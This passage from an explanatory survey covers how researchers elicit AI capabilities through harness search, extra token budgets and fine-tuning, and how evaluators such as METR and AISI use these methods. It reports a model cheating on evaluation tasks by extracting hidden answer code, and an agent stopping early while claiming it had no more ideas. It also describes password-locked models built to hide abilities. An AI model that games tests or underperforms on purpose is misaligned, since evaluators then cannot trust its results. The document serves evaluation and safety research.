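3. Have the coding agent search the folders, work out why earlier harnesses failed, and write one or more new ones.
4. Check that each new harness runs, score it on the same tasks, and save its results in the same way.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then run the best harnesses on the test set.

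A typical run tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. These are the main results:

| Tasks | Model | Hand-built comparison | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets | gpt-oss-120b | 40.9% | 48.6% |
| 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems | Average of five models | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 89 command-line tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 76.4% |
| 89 command-line tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5% | 37.6% |

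The strongest result is on text classification, where the new harness beat the hand-built one while putting less than a quarter as much text into the context. About two thirds of the gain came from one dataset on predicting criminal charges, but the new harness still led by 2.9 points on nine datasets that the search had never used.

In mathematics, the harness looked up similar solved problems in a collection of more than 500,000. Lee and colleagues report a gain of 4.7 points over no lookup, but retrieving just the five most similar problems gained 4.0 points, and the 0.7-point difference could easily be chance. One of the five models tested had also been used to choose the harness.

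Lee and colleagues used the same 89 command-line tasks for both searching and scoring, and the leads in the table amount to about two tasks each. Another hand-built harness, ForgeCode, was listed at 81.8% with Opus, but the researchers could not reproduce that score from its public code.

Meta-Harness tested whether the traces mattered by repeating the text classification search with less information. When the coding agent could read only code and scores, its median harness scored 34.6% on the development set. Adding written summaries of the runs raised the median to 34.9%, while giving the agent the full traces raised it to 50.0%. The summaries apparently left out details the agent needed to diagnose failures.

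Traces helped much less in a later variant, *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026), where replacing them with scores lowered the average result only from 0.611 to 0.604. The coding agent also received a file of strategies and common failures for each type of task, which may have supplied much of the same information as the traces. *MoMHa* searched for safety and low token use as well as accuracy. Its harnesses scored 0.781 on a safety test, compared with 0.569 for harnesses from a search for accuracy alone.

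### A plain prompt against workflows and agents

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, spent about six weeks building workflows by hand for 19 tasks in areas such as finance, medicine and planning. In June 2026 they compared these with simpler alternatives, all using DeepSeek-V3.1:

| System | Average score | Cost per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built workflow | 0.64 | $0.70 |
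| Agent with the same tools | 0.56 | $1.66 |
| Single prompt, tuned by hand | 0.56 | $0.46 |
| Single prompt, untuned | 0.47 | $0.44 |

The tuned prompt scored higher than the workflow on 9 of the 19 tasks, and most of its deficit in average score came from two tasks that require tools, such as looking up patient records. Without those two tasks, the tuned prompt averaged 0.62, the workflow 0.63 and the agent 0.55. Some tuned prompts described a procedure to follow, and a few used a second call to extract the answer. Without such procedures, the prompts averaged 0.50 over all 19 tasks.

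Kumar and colleagues then had a program learn workflows for eight of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the failures and rewrote the code, and the program kept changes that improved the score. The best version averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for the hand-built workflows.

That comparison favours the learned workflows, because each score comes from the best round, measured on the same tasks used to pick it. For three of the eight tasks, the learning methods also found ordinary Python programs that solved the task without calling the model. These programs extracted the numbers from the question and searched for a valid answer, and most of them worked on new questions too. They are useful, but they aren't evidence about how to get more from the language model. On three sets of reasoning puzzles where no such shortcut appeared, the same method raised the average only from 0.62 to 0.68.

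### Overfitting to the development set

A harness overfits if it does better on the development set than on new tasks of the same kind. One cause is luck in choosing the winner, which matters more with more candidates. If 60 harnesses all had a 50% chance of solving each of 89 tasks, the best would score about 62%. Real tasks are more predictable than coin tosses, so the effect is usually smaller. The other cause is that a harness may contain rules that suit only the development tasks.

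Meta-Harness may show some of this. Its best text classifier scored 56.7% on the development set, while the selected harness scored 48.6% on the test set, though the test set may also be harder.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, October 2026) is the most thorough held-out test. In this study, models built harnesses for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each model started from a nearly empty code repository, wrote a harness and used it to play five development games. It then read the scores and records of those games, revised the harness, and repeated the cycle once. No person edited the code or gave advice. The study covered nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three independent attempts each. Each attempt produced three harnesses, one original and two revised, and each harness was tested on the five development games and 20 others that the models had never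 received feedback on, for a total of 2,025 evaluations.

| | Development games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the first harness | 26.1 | 24.5 |
| Change after two revisions | +8.4 | +2.8 |

The 95% interval for the average change in score on the held-out games runs from −1.44 to +7.35, so the revisions may not have helped overall. Of the 27 final harnesses, 15 scored higher than the original on these games and 12 scored lower. Many of these changes could be noise, since ten runs of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of 4 points. Repeated runs confirmed one gain of about 31 points and one loss of about 17 points.

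The 5.6-point difference between the two changes is more certain (interval 1.8 to 9.8). It can't be explained by picking revisions that scored well by luck, because each revision replaced its parent regardless of its score. The models probably fitted their code to the five games, though those games may also have been easier to improve on.

In one revision, GPT-5.6 Sol replaced a chain of connected model calls with independent calls and a limited memory. The cost fell from $31 to $7 per game, but the held-out score also fell, from 44 to 22.

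No model kept its existing harness, although the instructions allowed it. Using whichever of the three versions did best on the development games would have given a held-out gain of 4.5 points (interval 0.8 to 8.7) and left only 5 harnesses worse than the original. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. *Self-Harness* (2026) builds a similar safeguard into the search by making small changes and running regression tests on each. *TTHE* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead continues the search during use, because a harness fixed in advance may not suit later tasks.

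Much better harnesses for these games exist. With Claude Opus 5, the self-revised harnesses averaged 40 on the held-out games, while Tycho, a harness developed under human direction, scored 100 on every public game. Human guidance may explain only part of the gap, because Tycho keeps a complete record of play and its developers used all the public games to choose its design. The experiment was also too short to show what a longer search could achieve. Lehmann and Vahdati cite another system that ran for 20 to 40 rounds with strict rules for accepting changes, and its gains did carry over.

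### Training the weights as well

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, measured what a search gives up by leaving the weights frozen. WHALE alternates between two phases. In the first, the model attempts each training task eight times, a verifier picks out the successful attempts, and the software fine-tunes the model on them. In the second, Meta-Harness looks for a better harness for the updated model. The experiments used Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion weights, or 4 billion for chess. These are the test scores in percent:

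| What changes | Questions with web-style search | Competition mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness only | 38.3 | 0.4 | 19.8 |
| Weights only | 38.3 | 15.4 | 22.2 |
| Prompts and weights | 35.3 | 17.9 | 25.7 |
| Harness and weights | 48.3 | 24.8 | 29.8 |

On mathematics problems, the untrained model ran out of tokens before finishing in 96% of its attempts. The search tested length limits, turn limits and a final request for the answer, but none helped much. Training on successful attempts, which were short enough to finish, cut that share to 31%. Harness changes also began to help after even a little training.

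For the search questions, the harness was the main obstacle. The original harness returned a single short passage per search and stopped after two turns. Improving it matched the best score from training, with about 6% as many attempts by the small model as training used. This figure excludes the work of the Claude model that wrote the harnesses.

The order of the updates also mattered. Completing all the training before searching for a harness scored 43.0% on the search questions and 15.6% in mathematics, well below the alternating method. A long phase of training probably adapts the model too closely to a harness that the search will later replace.

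These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked each method's best version on the test set, and the mathematics test has only 60 problems. The models are also very small. A leading commercial model has already had extensive training and rarely fails to finish an answer, so further training may help it less.

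## How evaluators estimate what a model could do with better elicitation

People can keep searching for better prompts and harnesses long after a model's release. Suppose a model fails its company's test of whether it can break into a protected network, but six months after release somebody builds a harness in which the same weights succeed. The company's test left an elicitation gap, and such gaps can be large. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort scored 36 points lower in a harness that discarded its private reasoning than in one that kept it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that omits how the testers elicited them is only a claim about one test configuration.

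Safety evaluators therefore look for a model's best performance, whereas most users care more about the average. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that measuring an average takes a large sample, but measuring the upper limit does not. An evaluator can give one agent plenty of resources, and a person can help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. A single well-checked success shows that the model can do the task, but even a hundred failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because a later attempt with a better prompt may succeed.

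METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suggests adding a safety margin to test results because the developer may improve the model's performance before the next round of tests, or outsiders may, particularly if they steal the weights.

### Converting gains into training compute

To choose a margin, evaluators need to know how large such improvements tend to be. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

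One of their examples uses the 2022 results for chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K. PaLM 62B scored 29.9% with written steps, and PaLM 540B scored 17.9% without them. Both models trained on the same 780 billion tokens, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their number of weights, and the larger model took about nine times as much (540/62). Written steps let the smaller model beat the larger one, so the gain was more than 9. For PaLM 8B, written steps lowered the score, so the gain was below 1.

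These are some of the estimates:

| Technique | Needs training? | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | No | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on two others | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | No | Over 9 on several benchmarks | Up to 10 times |
| LATS, an agent with tree search | No | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times |
| Toolformer, a model trained to use tools | Yes | From 1 (no gain) to over 20 | Unchanged |
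| Trained verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Yes | Over 26 on word problems | 200 times |

Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. However, of the methods with an estimate in the summary table, only few-shot prompting, chain of thought and LATS need no training. The others involve fine-tuning, which typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, so anyone with the weights could afford it.

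Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in the individual figures, which they derived from other researchers' papers. Those researchers may have picked benchmarks on which their methods did especially well. PaLM 540B also had too little training data for its size, which inflates the gain from chain of thought, and data from other models gave smaller gains. A high figure can also mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular benchmark. One estimation method put the gain from fine-tuning and majority voting on competition mathematics at 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues consider implausible.

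The survey also covers models from 2023 and earlier, and developers have since trained some of these techniques into their models, so its numbers are a poor guide to the margin that a 2026 model needs. Evaluators still use similar numbers, though. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, guidance from the UK government's AI Security Institute, mentions improvements comparable to increasing training compute five to twenty times.

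### Agents that stop too early

An agent can also underperform because it gives up. In a June 2026 experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find a prompt that would make a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write poems that a judge would rate highly. The judge was another copy of Opus 4.6 with hidden preferences, and the agent had a limited budget of ratings it could request. With larger budgets, the agent requested more ratings but left a larger share unused.

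The researchers made two main changes. First, they added a prompt in which they told the agent that near-perfect scores were possible and advised it to keep trying very different ideas, compare them in controlled tests and study the best and worst poems. Second, they set up the software so that whenever an agent submitted its result, a fresh agent took over and received the submitted prompt, a summary and all the earlier ratings. Together, the changes roughly doubled the final score at every budget.

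Only part of the gain came from using more of the rating budget. The prompt raised scores without increasing the number of ratings used, although the agent wrote about 1.3 times as many tokens with a budget of 10,000. The handoff made the agent use more ratings at that budget. With a budget of 1,000, replacing agents at regular intervals raised the score even though they already used nearly all their ratings. Those runs used about 2.4 times as many tokens, so much of the improvement per rating probably came from more thinking between ratings.

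Forcing the agent to continue worked less well. When the software required it to use 95% of the ratings, the agent used many of them to re-rate old prompts in large batches. When the software answered every submission with a request to work harder, the agent wrote in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of ideas or could not improve further. On average, these runs still had more than half their budget left at that point.

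The doubling is weak evidence about other tasks, since it comes from five judges and one kind of problem. The prompt also told the model that a near-perfect solution exists, which a user with a real problem may not know. For GPT-5.5, that information alone raised the score from 0.13 to 0.41.

### Time horizons in different harnesses

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which it expects an agent to succeed half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a human expert. METR runs an agent on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

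Most of these measurements use one of two general harnesses, the ReAct loop or Triframe, which has several copies of the model propose and rate each action before it carries out the best one. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR doesn't test models in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and that METR's own software is almost certainly worse. However, METR had tried both products in 2025 without seeing major improvements.

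In February, METR (2026) repeated the comparison with newer versions. It recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the data to see whether differences could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%, so Codex may have been slightly worse, but the difference was not significant. Popular coding harnesses also mostly performed alike on SWE-bench.

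The comparison could still have missed a moderate difference. METR's adapters for the two products were somewhat rough, and people normally use these products interactively. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help even though there was no user.

Older models may have been more sensitive. When METR (2026) moved its tests to new infrastructure in January, it ran five models on the same tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 had significantly longer time horizons in the old system (9 minutes versus 6 for GPT-4o, and 94 versus 78 for o3). The three Claude models showed no significant difference. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a larger gap from a 2025 forecasting study, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

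Unequal elicitation effort can also distort comparisons between models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports that METR, for its original time-horizon paper, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models and less on the others.

### What larger token budgets uncover

With recent models, the limit on tokens can matter more than the choice of harness. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models in one simple harness with far larger budgets than usual. The harness compacted old turns, and the models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table shows the average gain over the highest budget that published tests typically allow:

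| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in this study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

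The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because the starting token budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens instead, and reports that increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance on software tasks by about 25%.

These scores also measure coverage, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. In half the attempts, the software told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The higher figure is more realistic for tasks like hacking, where the attacker can see whether an attack has worked, than for unsolved scientific questions, which have no answer key.

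Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. AISI has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI estimated that, 80% of the time, one recent model could complete hacking tasks about 40 minutes long with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours long with 50 million.

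The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models from the past year, AISI's trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

More tokens do not always help. When METR raised the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, a preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon barely changed. Evaluators therefore have to check the effect of the token limit separately for each model and set of tasks.

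### Fine-tuning as a search for hidden abilities

An evaluator with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model on the task. If a few examples are enough to produce a complex skill, the model very probably had most of it already. Evaluators can't check whether they have found everything an ordinary model can do, because nobody knows its full ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore built models with deliberately hidden abilities.

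They trained each model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. One programming model with 7 billion weights, for example, wrote code like a model with 1 billion. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back:

- **Good examples:** In programming and mathematics, a single high-quality solution was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each one contains less information.
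- **Examples from one area:** Fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked others, even if each had its own password.
- **Poor examples:** Solutions from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many there were.
- **Rewards only:** Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in programming. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

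The last two results matter most for dangerous abilities. If a model can do something that no human expert can, nobody can write good examples of it, and reinforcement learning may never produce a successful attempt.

The experiments show that fine-tuning can recover a locked ability without the phrase that unlocks it. They did not compare fine-tuning with prompting directly, because the locks were not designed to withstand clever prompts. Abilities hidden for natural reasons may be harder to find. In a test with very small networks, those that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it later.

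Fine-tuning also cannot show what a model would do with new tools or a better harness, so evaluators may need both approaches. The choice depends partly on which attackers they are worried about. AISI's protocol recommends considering different attackers' skills, knowledge and computing resources. Someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can fine-tune them freely, while a customer who can only send text depends on prompts and harnesses.

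### What evaluators do, and what a failed search can prove

METR (2024) recommends that evaluators use the best-performing version of the model and harness, and separate "spurious" failures, which have a simple fix such as correcting a broken tool, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. *METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR chooses and adjusts the harness on a small development set, then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set. It also checks whether the agent cheated and whether it had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

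Developers can help evaluators elicit a model's abilities. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to the model's raw chain of thought, a "railfree" version of the model, and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. The result was still unclear because the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust, and its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR judged the risk partly from other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and from the long-term trend.

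Under AISI's protocol, researchers should set a proper baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data separate and report methods that failed as well as those that worked. AISI now also tests models at several token budgets and checks whether they keep solving new tasks as the budget grows.

None of this can prove that a model lacks an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the ability, such as one containing a French dictionary for a translation test, does not count. There are far too many reasonable prompts to try them all. Fine-tuning narrows the search but can also miss an ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that fine-tuning may need more examples than evaluators have, and that a model's best strategy may be unlike anything a human would demonstrate.

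A developer can still claim, more narrowly, that people with certain skills and resources are unlikely to get much more from the model than the evaluators did. The evidence is stronger if the evaluators tried several methods and their scores stopped improving. Even then, the plateau may result from how the model was tested. HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual budget for all six models, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that other harnesses or ways of dividing the budget might still raise them.
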